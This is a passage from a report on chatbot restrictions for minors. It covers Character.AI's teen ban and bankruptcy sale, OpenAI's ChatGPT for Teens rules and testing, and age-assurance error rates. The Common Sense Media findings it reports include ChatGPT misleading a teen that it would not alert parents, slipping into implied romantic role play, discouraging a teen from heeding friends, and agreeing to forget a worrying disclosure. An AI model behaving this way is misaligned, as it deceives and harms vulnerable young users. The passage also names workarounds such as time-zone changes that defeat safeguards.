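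Nobody appears to have published a count of minors who kept chatting after 25 November 2025. The attorneys general argue that the ban applies only to users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, and that users can get round it. Some minors therefore almost certainly kept chatting, but there could have been thousands of them or hundreds of thousands. The company could have narrowed that range by publishing how many self-declared adults its age checks later reclassified as minors.

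### The bankruptcy, and what the company blames for it

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (case number 26-11603), less than eleven months after the ban took effect. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running and would otherwise wind it down.

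Character.AI, which has filed for bankruptcy, attributed its lack of cash in a court application to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its public statement cited legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds", as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reported. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million and reports that the company blamed high development costs. The company does not say that ending open-ended chat for teenagers caused the bankruptcy.

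The company's accounts also make the ban an unlikely main cause. Adams set them out in a declaration to the court, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny summarised:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Spending on computing, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total, or about $7 million a month |
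| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total, or about $2.5 million a month |
| Highest monthly revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

In 2024, when minors could still chat freely, Character.AI's monthly spending on computing was more than twice its revenue in its best month ever. It then cut that cost by about half, partly by renting cheaper chips and adapting models released by others instead of developing its own. Even so, its best month of revenue would not have covered the average monthly computing bill for 2026, let alone salaries. The ban may have widened the gap somewhat, because the company had begun showing advertisements in mid-2025 and teenagers who stop chatting see fewer of them, but getting back a tenth of its users would not have closed it.

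Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, argues that many AI companies have costs like these, and that the larger ones survive because they can keep raising money or subsidise their chatbots with advertising revenue. If he is right, Character.AI's failure is weak evidence of whether a company can afford to exclude minors.

The pressure that led to the ban may also have contributed to the bankruptcy. The company lists its legal costs among the causes, and many of the claims against it concerned children. Dupré (2026) noted in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company had settled several of the families' lawsuits earlier in 2026. The ban could limit future claims, but it did not affect those arising from the years before.

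### What the attorneys general want from a buyer

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia sent the court a 28-page notice. They warned the court and any bidder that a buyer would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They did not oppose a sale but reserved the right to object later. Bot Mutiny reports that they had been negotiating terms with Character Technologies before it filed but had not reached an agreement.

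The notice sets nine conditions for a sale, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. On safety, the states want a buyer to:

- check ages by some means beyond a birth date that the user types in;
- restrict open-ended chat for minors;
- remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers;
- have safeguards for users in crisis;
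- stop making misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

On privacy, they want:

- a privacy programme;
- an opt-out from advertising that follows the user's account from one device to another;
- no use of chats to train models beyond what users and parents validly agreed to;
- a chance for all users to delete their data before any sale.

The condition on open-ended chat matters most for the ban. The states pointed out that the company had adopted the restriction voluntarily and that it or a new owner could drop it at any time. A buyer who needed revenue might well be tempted to do so, since reopening the chats would bring back an audience at little cost. If the court made the condition part of the sale, the new owner would have to keep the ban.

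The privacy conditions reflect how much the company knows about its users. It holds the text of their chats and audio calls, including what minors told it about their mental health. The states argue that it can be impossible to anonymize this data before sharing it, as companies often promise to do, because a long chat may mention a person's job, home life and whereabouts in enough detail to identify them. They also believe that the company has recorded many children's chats as adults', because by their account it lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025.

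*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's 48-page draft sale contract, which bidders received in early November, contained none of the nine conditions. The judge could still write conditions into the order approving a sale.

### The sale

Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, and planned to hire most of its staff, Dupré reports. Disney did not offer to run the app. For that, Character.AI chose another opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid $10 million. The LLC had been registered in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI tried to keep the identity of the LLC's owners secret.

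The attorneys general, now numbering 42, asked the court to reject the deal. According to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reported that each chat would come with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said in a statement that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and that nothing would stop it from reselling the chats (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

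The states' legal argument relies partly on a sentence in Character.AI's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." US bankruptcy law provides for an independent privacy ombudsman when a sale would break a company's promise not to transfer its customers' personal data. Bot Mutiny argues that Character.AI never made that promise, because its policy allowed transfers. The quoted sentence is consistent with that reading, since a company can refuse to sell data as a business and still reserve the right to transfer it to a new owner. Most users, especially 14-year-olds, would probably not have noticed the difference, but that is a better argument for adding conditions to the sale than for calling it a breach of promise.

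On 24 November Judge Brendan Shannon accepted Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The auction was on 1 December, and Character.AI announced the result the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million.

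The company also answered the objections, saying that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer" because the new owner would run the service and needed the chat histories so that users could continue their conversations. This partly justifies the transfer, since a character that has lost two years of conversation is of little use to the user. The company added that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

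This concession addresses the point that had caused the most alarm, but it leaves two gaps. Children whom Character.AI recorded as adults will presumably be transferred with the adults. The exclusion of "under-18 users" may also depend on users' current age. Someone who was 16 and a half in March 2025 has since turned 18, so chats from that person's childhood could pass to the buyer as an adult's unless the contract says otherwise. The announcement does not address the states' other demands, such as the right to delete data or the limits on training. It says the buyer is committed to "high safety and privacy standards" but does not mention open-ended chat.

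*Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court had not approved either sale as of 6 December. Judge Shannon has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. The states still opposed the platform sale after the auction.

The announcement does not cover what will happen to teenagers who still use Stories. If their accounts do not move to the new owner, they will lose the creative tools and their old chats as well. The new owner could let them register again, or it could bar everyone under 18 from Character.AI, as some other companies have done across their whole service.

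### Services that admit only adults

Anthropic's terms require users of its Claude apps to be at least 18. The company has no version for teenagers, and it closes any account it finds belongs to a minor. It never offered the apps to minors, so it had no access to withdraw, but the effect on a 16-year-old is the same as a ban.

An age floor is simple to state, and the company does not have to decide which topics suit a 13-year-old, build a second model or give parents a dashboard. It also excludes far more than companionship. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for teenagers but kept storytelling, whereas Anthropic's rule also keeps them from using Claude for chemistry revision. Such a broad exclusion is harder to justify if the concern is emotional dependence, and easier if the company thinks it cannot reliably separate companionship from other uses. The loss to teenagers also depends on what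 else is available, and those who want help with chemistry can use ChatGPT or Gemini.

Anthropic's rule covers the company's own apps but not every product that runs on its models. In 2024 Anthropic changed its policy to let other companies build products for minors on Claude if they add safeguards such as content moderation and monitoring. A 14-year-old who isn't allowed to use the Claude app could therefore use the same model through a school's tutoring program. The two policies are consistent if Anthropic thinks, much as Character.AI did, that the danger lies in unsupervised, open-ended use.

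The minimum age does not keep all teenagers out. In Pew's survey, 3% of American teenagers said they used Claude. Some may have used it through another company's product, but others probably claimed to be adults.

False ages are a more serious problem for companion apps because these apps are designed to offer the kind of relationship that worries regulators. The American company Luka says its app Replika, which offers each user a single AI friend or partner, is for adults. Nomi, a similar app, has a minimum age of 18. In October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Nomi, two other companion apps and Character.AI to explain how they protected children.

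Italy's data protection authority has taken the strongest action against Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the app's developer, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and their gender, but did not check their age or block people who said in conversation that they were minors. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had claimed to exclude minors but had no way to do so, and that it lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data. Luka had introduced age checks after the 2023 order, but the authority found those inadequate too.

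## Redesigns: chatbots that stay open to teenagers but behave differently

Anthropic and Luka bar minors, at least on paper. OpenAI lets anyone aged 13 or over use ChatGPT but limits what the chatbot does with those under 18. It tries to remove the behaviour that makes a chatbot feel like a friend or partner. ChatGPT is the most important example because American children name it more often than any other chatbot. OpenAI has also published its rules for minors, so outsiders can compare them with what the chatbot does.

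### Parental controls and distress alerts

OpenAI promised parental controls on 2 September 2025 (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025) and released them on 29 September (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then choose a restricted version of the chatbot with less content about subjects such as dieting, sex and hate speech, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025). The parent can also switch off memory, voice mode, image generation and the use of chats to improve OpenAI's models, and set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable.

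The memory switch matters most for companionship. With memory off, a teenager who returns every evening has to explain everything again, which makes the chatbot less useful as a companion and probably as a tutor too. OpenAI leaves memory on by default for teenagers, so most presumably have it.

The controls also include emergency alerts. OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it flags. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out, but does not share the conversation. According to Claims Journal, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said parents should learn enough to talk to their child while the child keeps some privacy. Meta's alerts, which came ten months later, follow almost the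 same procedure.

Parents may not be able to rely on these alerts. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment from autumn 2026, testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each one to a parent's. They then wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived. In separate tests that ran for weeks, the testers received four alerts. The two that came before OpenAI launched its teenage version in August arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, while the two after the launch arrived within an hour.

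Common Sense Media concludes that the alerts depend on how much troubling material an account has accumulated, not on how serious a message is, but four alerts are too few to establish that. When OpenAI reviewed a draft, it said instead that accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. OpenAI's reviewers may also have seen some of the conversations and decided against an alert, which the testers could not have known. Either way, a parent who links accounts in the afternoon cannot count on hearing about a crisis that evening.

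The chatbot's replies can also mislead teenagers about these alerts. On one linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents. A teenager who believed this and later found out that OpenAI had sent an alert would have good reason to feel deceived.

### The rules for under-18s

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. It trains its models to follow the document, but acknowledged in the October 2025 version that they did not yet fully do so (OpenAI, 2025).

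OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. The rules at its upper levels override anything a user asks for, and OpenAI wrote that some of them could vary with the user's age. Users can override the guidelines at the lowest level without mentioning them. Asking ChatGPT to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly allows it to swear. A rule against romance with minors would be useless at that level, because a teenager could cancel it by asking the chatbot to play a boyfriend.

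OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its Model Spec on 18 December 2025, after showing an early draft to the American Psychological Association. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to putting teenagers' safety first "even when it may conflict with other goals", encouraging offline relationships, and neither talking down to teenagers nor treating them as adults. The model must take extra care with subjects including self-harm, romantic or sexualised role play, dangerous activities, disordered eating and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

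According to Fox News, the rules say ChatGPT must avoid immersive romantic role play and first-person intimacy with teenagers, as well as violent or sexual role play, even when it is not graphic. It should not help teenagers hide risky behaviour from their caregivers. The limits still apply when a teenager presents the request as fiction, history or schoolwork. Otherwise, a teenager could easily get around them by typing "write a story in which you are my girlfriend". But this provision could also prevent a 16-year-old from rehearsing *Romeo and Juliet* with ChatGPT.

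These rules dealt mainly with dangerous or sexual content. In August 2026 OpenAI added stricter ones about the chatbot's relationship with teenagers. Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, told the Associated Press that staff had listed the cues that might make a teenager "develop a relationship" to the model (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, ABC News, 2026). ChatGPT may not use terms of endearment with minors, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports Jonas's summary that ChatGPT "shouldn't call itself a friend" or give the impression that it is sentient or has feelings of its own.

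The wording in the Model Spec is weaker than Jonas's summary. As Common Sense Media quotes it, the model "should take extra care not to initiate relational framing", for instance by "proactively" calling itself the user's friend. That sentence does not specify how far the model may go along when a lonely teenager asks it to be a friend.

### What ChatGPT for Teens switches off

OpenAI combined these rules with its earlier tools in ChatGPT for Teens, which it began introducing worldwide on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and interface features that OpenAI applies to the ordinary ChatGPT, rather than a separate product. A user gets it automatically after giving an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's age prediction software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* presents it as a tool for learning, and many of the new features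 are for homework.

OpenAI's rules forbid four of the six kinds of behaviour that matter for companionship. The other two, memory and late-night use, stay available unless someone in the family changes a setting.

| Behaviour | What OpenAI does for minors | What Common Sense Media's testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sexual role play | Forbids it, even when it is not explicit | ChatGPT refused open requests but sometimes played a partner when the cue was indirect |
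| Claims to be conscious, have feelings or be physically present | Forbids them | ChatGPT denied having feelings when asked directly, but spoke of its likes and interests |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | Forbids it | ChatGPT seldom suggested talking to an adult about attachment to the chatbot |
| Helping to hide risky behaviour | Forbids it | ChatGPT agreed to forget a worrying disclosure |
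| Memory of earlier chats | Leaves it on; a linked parent can switch it off | Testers left it on |
| Late-night use | Allows it unless a parent or teenager sets quiet hours | Changing the device's time zone got round quiet hours |

Quiet hours are among the stronger controls because they close the app and stop the teenager from opening a chat, though a teenager who knows the time-zone trick can get back in. Study Hours, which start new chats in a tutoring mode, are much weaker. The setting puts a short tag in front of the teenager's message, and deleting the tag once brings back the normal chatbot for the rest of that chat.

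OpenAI also reminds teenagers to take breaks. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that a reminder should appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Common Sense Media's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers sent close to 400 prompts across several chats. The software apparently measured the length of one chat, so a teenager who started a new chat for each subject could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing a reminder.

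### Whether the chatbot stopped acting like a friend

Common Sense Media was already testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026. After the launch, its testers repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts. This comparison is more informative than a single round of tests, but it cannot isolate the effect of the new version because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model over the summer. The testers also did not try voice mode or the tone settings.

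In the part of the testing relevant to companionship, testers used the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old to send 168 prompts about relationships and growing up. The replies after the launch were mostly equivalent to the earlier ones, and a few were nearly identical. ChatGPT gave its favourite colour as "probably deep blue" and told a tester that "curiosity is my closest equivalent to a hobby". When a tester asked whether they could talk all night, it agreed and mentioned the importance of sleep. When another said that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me," after acknowledging the friends' concern.

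Common Sense Media criticises chatbots for phrases that imply feelings, but some of its examples, such as "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting", are ordinary courtesies and seem harmless. A chatbot that avoided them would sound cold to an upset 14-year-old, and few teenagers would conclude from them that the software has feelings. The reply about talking too much is more serious because it weakens advice from real friends just when a teenager has mentioned a possible problem. ChatGPT handled other relationships differently, reliably suggesting that testers turn to a trusted adult when they described a threatening stranger or an aggressive brother.

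The rules on romance worked better. ChatGPT refused every prompt that openly asked for romantic or sexual role play, both before and after the launch. When a tester confessed to a crush on it, it replied that it could not return the feeling but that they could "keep chatting in a friendly way". It was less consistent when the romance was only implied, and answered "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner. A filter that looks only for overt romance will miss jealousy, which may do more to make a relationship feel real.

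Requests for secrecy also caused problems. One tester told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then claimed to have been joking and asked it to forget this and tell nobody. ChatGPT replied, "Okay, I've removed those disclosures from memory", though it also recommended talking to an adult. This removed information that the chatbot might have needed to respond properly the next day, although deleting a note at the user's request is normally good privacy practice.

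The launch may have changed so little partly because OpenAI already wanted ChatGPT to behave this way with everyone. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside the company, says the default personality should be warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". It also rejects giving the assistant a fictional backstory or romantic interests. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI already tested its models for replies that might reinforce "emotional reliance", which it defines as unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. OpenAI made its existing aim stricter for teenagers, but the model had already been falling short of that aim.

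The results also count against a popular criticism of the launch. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the teenage version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful human-like behaviour at will and chooses not to for adults. If OpenAI could do this at will, the teenage accounts should have changed more than they did. Ordinary software can switch off memory or close the app at night, but a friendly manner is spread through everything the model writes, and instructions reduce it only partly.

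OpenAI also lets teenagers choose how "warm" and "enthusiastic" the chatbot is, along with its voice and colours. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which Common Sense Media published at the launch, Torney and Radesky worry that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model is told to say about itself. OpenAI maintains that these settings make the app personal without "blurring the line" between a tool and a human relationship, which is easier to believe of an accent colour than of warmth.

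### The October 2026 Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values that apply to users of every age: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

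Two of the general changes could still affect teenagers who use ChatGPT for company. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one of them, a new subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. A model that takes thirty evenings of chat into account could respond to a habit that no single message reveals, but it could equally become better at being the friend the teenager wants.

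OpenAI also retired much of its style guidance, including a section that told the model to be curious, which Mowshowitz regrets. That section may be partly why ChatGPT called curiosity the closest thing it has to a hobby. If so, removing it could help slightly with minors. Common Sense Media finished its tests a month before the update, so its results cannot show whether the removal helped.

### The plan for erotic chat limited to adults

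While OpenAI was adding restrictions for minors, it planned to relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica, describing this as a way to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). When people objected, he answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

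The plan mattered for minors because OpenAI's rules for teenagers protect only users it recognises as teenagers. A 15-year-old with an adult account already misses those protections, and an erotic mode could have given that teenager access to sexual conversation as well. Altman's promise to limit the mode to verified adults was supposed to prevent this, so the plan's safety depended largely on how well the verification worked.

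OpenAI never released the mode, which TechSpot says was planned for the first quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the Financial Times reported in late March that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely after two delays and opposition from staff, advisers and investors. OpenAI confirmed the hold and said it was focusing on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

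The second reason resembles the one Character.AI gave for ending open-ended chat for minors, which was that nobody yet knew the long-term effects. OpenAI applied this caution to erotic conversation, including for adults, but kept friendly open-ended conversation available to 13-year-olds. Those decisions are compatible if sex is what makes attachment to a chatbot risky, but if the risk comes from constant, agreeable company, OpenAI should have applied its caution to friendly conversation instead.

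### Google, Snap, xAI and Microsoft

Teenagers can also use assistants from Google, Snap, xAI and Microsoft. The measures described here date from 2023 to 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to teenagers in late 2023, with stricter content limits than adults had. In 2025 it began offering Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental supervision service, where parents can also switch Gemini off. Character.AI took open-ended chat away from 17-year-olds the same year.

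Snap's My AI is a general assistant that looks a lot like a companion. In 2023 Snap put it at the top of Snapchat's chat lists, above users' friends, and let users name it and customise its avatar. Snap said My AI takes a user's age into account in its replies. Since early 2024, parents who use Snapchat's Family Center have been able to stop My AI from replying to their teenager.

xAI added companions to its Grok app in July 2025. The best known is Ani, an animated character who flirts and becomes more intimate as the user spends time with her. xAI's terms at the time allowed teenagers to use Grok with a parent's permission. TechSpot describes Grok as "famed for its Spicy mode and less strict guardrails". Of the companies discussed here, xAI has gone furthest in putting an assistant and a romantic companion in the same app, so the age limits within that app matter a great deal.

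Microsoft's best-known restriction applies to users of every age. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its consumer AI division, said in October 2025 that the company would not offer erotic chat and that he wanted to build AI that parents would trust their children to use. Because the limit applies to everyone, teenagers cannot avoid it by lying about their age, but it covers only sexual content. In the same month, Microsoft gave Copilot an animated face called Mico and a longer memory, both of which make an assistant more appealing as a companion.

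### A supportive friend every evening

Suppose the 15-year-old who didn't get into the school band opens ChatGPT at nine every evening and asks it to be a supportive friend for half an hour. The account lists the teenager's real birth date, and the conversation is never romantic or dangerous. The teenager just wants someone to ask about their day and take their side.

OpenAI's rules allow most of this. ChatGPT may ask about the day, sympathise and encourage the teenager to try again. It should not call itself a friend or say it missed them, and should steer them towards people they know. Going by the tests, it would probably be warm and deny having feelings if asked, but also invite the teenager to come back whenever they like. By the second week it would remember the audition, because memory is on by default.

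None of the other safeguards is likely to interrupt the habit. The break reminder should appear after 90 minutes, and these conversations last only half an hour. Quiet hours that begin at ten don't affect a conversation at nine. The parents would get no alert, because nobody is in acute distress. OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence should apply, but each evening's conversation may look like ordinary kindness. The same half hour could comfort a teenager who has plenty of friends or become a substitute for friends to one who has none, and the chatbot often lacks the information to distinguish the two cases.

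Other services give different answers to the same teenager:

| Service | Answer to the request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Refuses | Minors have no open-ended chat |
| Claude | Refuses | Anthropic admits only adults to its own apps |
| Meta's AI characters | Refuse for now | Meta has paused teenagers' access |
| Meta AI | Allows it within limits | Chat stays open, without romance or sex; supervising parents can see topics |
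| ChatGPT | Allows it within limits | Support is allowed, but claims of friendship or feelings are not |

The age limits and parental switches on Gemini, My AI, Copilot and Grok determine whether a teenager can open a chat, but not how the chatbot should respond when the teenager asks it to be a friend. That request feels most natural with My AI, because the teenager may already have named it and finds it in the same list as their friends.

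Every refusal in the table comes from closing a product or a function to minors. Neither of the assistants that stay open refuses outright, and it is doubtful that they should. A rule strict enough to stop the nightly conversation would also stop a teenager from asking for advice after a bad day, unless the chatbot counted how often these conversations happened. A limit on frequency might work better, but ChatGPT's break reminders respond to long sessions, so a short conversation every night would not trigger them.

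### The same use under another name

Closing persona products while leaving assistants open misses some of the use that worries parents. A teenager who has lost a character can describe it to a general assistant and ask it to play the part. Juno, the imaginary touring drummer, was only a few lines of instructions that a 15-year-old could type. OpenAI forbids some of the roles a teenager might assign, but a cheerful drummer who calls the user "bandmate" wouldn't break its rules against romance or violence. Its rule about claiming feelings would apply, but the tests suggest ChatGPT would follow it inconsistently.

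Still, closing the characters makes role-play harder for teenagers to start and keep up. A character on Meta's or Character.AI's service is already in its role when the teenager arrives, and somebody has often designed it to be attractive. With an assistant, the teenager has to think of the role, write it and perhaps restore it whenever the assistant falls back into its usual manner, and many will not bother. The assistants that remain available to teenagers also refuse direct requests for romance more reliably than Meta's chatbots did in the 2025 tests. If romantic attachment is the main concern, closing the characters and restricting the assistants probably deals with much of it.

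It is unknown how many teenagers moved from characters to assistants. Surveys show that many use ChatGPT and some confide in it, but not whether they used to confide in a character. OpenAI and Meta could find out by checking whether personal evening conversations on teenagers' accounts became more common after Character.AI's ban in November 2025 and Meta's pause. A clear rise would mean that the restrictions had partly moved the problem to products with a different design. If there was no clear rise, most of the teenagers presumably spent that time on something else.

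A rule about behaviour avoids this problem in principle, because it applies to both a drummer persona and a homework helper, but it is much harder to check. Anyone with a teenage account can see within a minute whether Character.AI offers open-ended chat. But Common Sense Media needed thousands of prompts to show that ChatGPT still talked like a friend, and OpenAI can change the model at any time. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the safeguards work. As a narrower remedy, it proposes that ChatGPT direct teenagers who become attached to it to someone they trust, as it already does when they have trouble with other people.

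## How companies decide who is a minor

A company can apply a pause, ban or redesign only to the minors it identifies. The four methods of age assurance are asking for a birth date, predicting age from how someone uses an account, estimating it from a face, and checking an identity document. Most companies combine several of these and start with the ones that bother users least.

### The four methods

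Asking for a birth date is easy and reveals little about the user, but it relies entirely on honesty. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that ticking a box to confirm being over 18 "won't do" for chatbots. Many Character.AI users did declare that they were under 18, but most of them signed up when doing so restricted them fairly little. Tighter restrictions make declared ages less reliable because they give minors more reason to lie.

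A declared age also appears elsewhere in a company's systems. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) examines Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI under a Colorado privacy law. It lists the age given at sign-up and age data in network traffic among the ways platforms can tell that a user is a minor.

Age prediction software looks for patterns that distinguish minors' accounts from adults'. Typically, a company trains the software on accounts whose ages it has some reason to trust. The software then scores every other account on how likely it is to belong to a minor, and the company treats accounts above a chosen threshold as minors'. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals such as how long an account has existed, the hours when the user is usually active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in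 ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about.

An account that is inactive during school hours and used for quadratic equations in the evening probably belongs to a pupil, but it could belong to a maths teacher or a father helping with homework. Such mistakes mostly affect adults whose habits resemble a teenager's. New accounts are also hard to judge because they have no history.

Age prediction doesn't require users to provide new information, but the company has to analyse everyone's behaviour to identify minors. On a chatbot service, much of that behaviour is private conversation.

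Meta searches more widely for children under 13, who may not use Facebook or Instagram. Its software checks posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades, and in some countries also scans photos and videos, according to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026). DW's *How Meta wants to profile 13-year-olds on Insta, Facebook* (2026) warned that a birthday photo with too few candles could get an account blocked.

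Meta's photo scanning caused some confusion about what the software measures. In May 2026, PPC Land ran the headline *Meta's AI can now spot underage users by their bone structure*. In July, Meta corrected its own announcement to say that the software recognises general visual patterns that suggest a child is in the picture, and does not use biometric data or identify anyone. This makes it less intrusive than facial recognition, but it still examines family photos for a purpose their owners may not expect.

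For facial age estimation, the user takes a selfie or a short video. Persona, a company that runs age checks for other firms, describes a process in which software first checks the image quality, and a model then estimates an age from the face without needing to identify the person. This helps adults who have no identity documents, but a face doesn't clearly show whether someone is 17 or 18. A company can therefore accept only faces that look at least 21, for example, and ask everyone else for a document. A wider margin stops more 17-year-olds but also requires more 19-year-olds to show a document.

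Age verification relies on an identity document or an official record. When Persona checks a document for OpenAI, it reads the date of birth and compares the photo with a selfie, which makes it harder for a teenager to use an older brother's licence. Unlike a face, a genuine document can show whether someone is 17 or 18. But some adults have no suitable document, and the check reveals a person's name, face and exact date of birth to a company that only needs to know whether they are at least 18.

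Persona's *Verifying Age* acknowledges that no single technology is perfectly accurate for everyone. It recommends starting with an easy method, such as a selfie, and asking for a document only when necessary. Most users then never have to show a document. It is required only of people whose age the easier methods could not determine, including adults who look young.

### Why a good model still flags many adults

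Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 100,000 belong to minors, about the same share as declared themselves minors on Character.AI. Its age prediction model correctly flags 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. All the rates in this example are invented.

The model flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and 45,000, or 5%, of the 900,000 adults. One in three of the 135,000 flagged accounts belongs to an adult, even though the model classifies 95% of adults correctly. This happens because there are nine times as many adults as minors, so a small error rate among adults produces many mistakes.

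The company can change the balance by moving the threshold. With a stricter threshold, the software needs stronger evidence before it flags anyone:

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Number of adults flagged | Adults as a share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 98% | 15% | 2,000 | 135,000 | 58% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
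| Stricter | 70% | 1% | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |

Moving from the original threshold to the stricter one wrongly flags 36,000 fewer adults but misses 20,000 more minors. Only a better model could reduce both errors. The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged accounts. Wrongly flagging 36,000 more adults may be acceptable to find 20,000 more minors if the adults only have to take a selfie, but it seems much harder to justify if the company closes their accounts.

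How often the model wrongly flags an account as a minor's also hinges on the share of minors among users. On a service meant for adults, perhaps only 20,000 of the million accounts belong to minors. With its original threshold, the model would flag 18,000 of those accounts and 49,000 adults' accounts, so almost three in four flagged accounts would belong to adults. A service that admits only adults therefore has particular reason to check carefully before it closes an account.

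Appeals correct many of these mistakes but introduce new ones. Suppose all 45,000 adults flagged in the first case take a facial age test and 95% pass. The service still treats the other 2,250 as children. If 20,000 of the minors it found also take the test and 10% pass, another 2,000 minors get adult access, bringing the total to 12,000. A company that reported only the accuracy of its first check would leave out both groups.

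### What the measured error rates show

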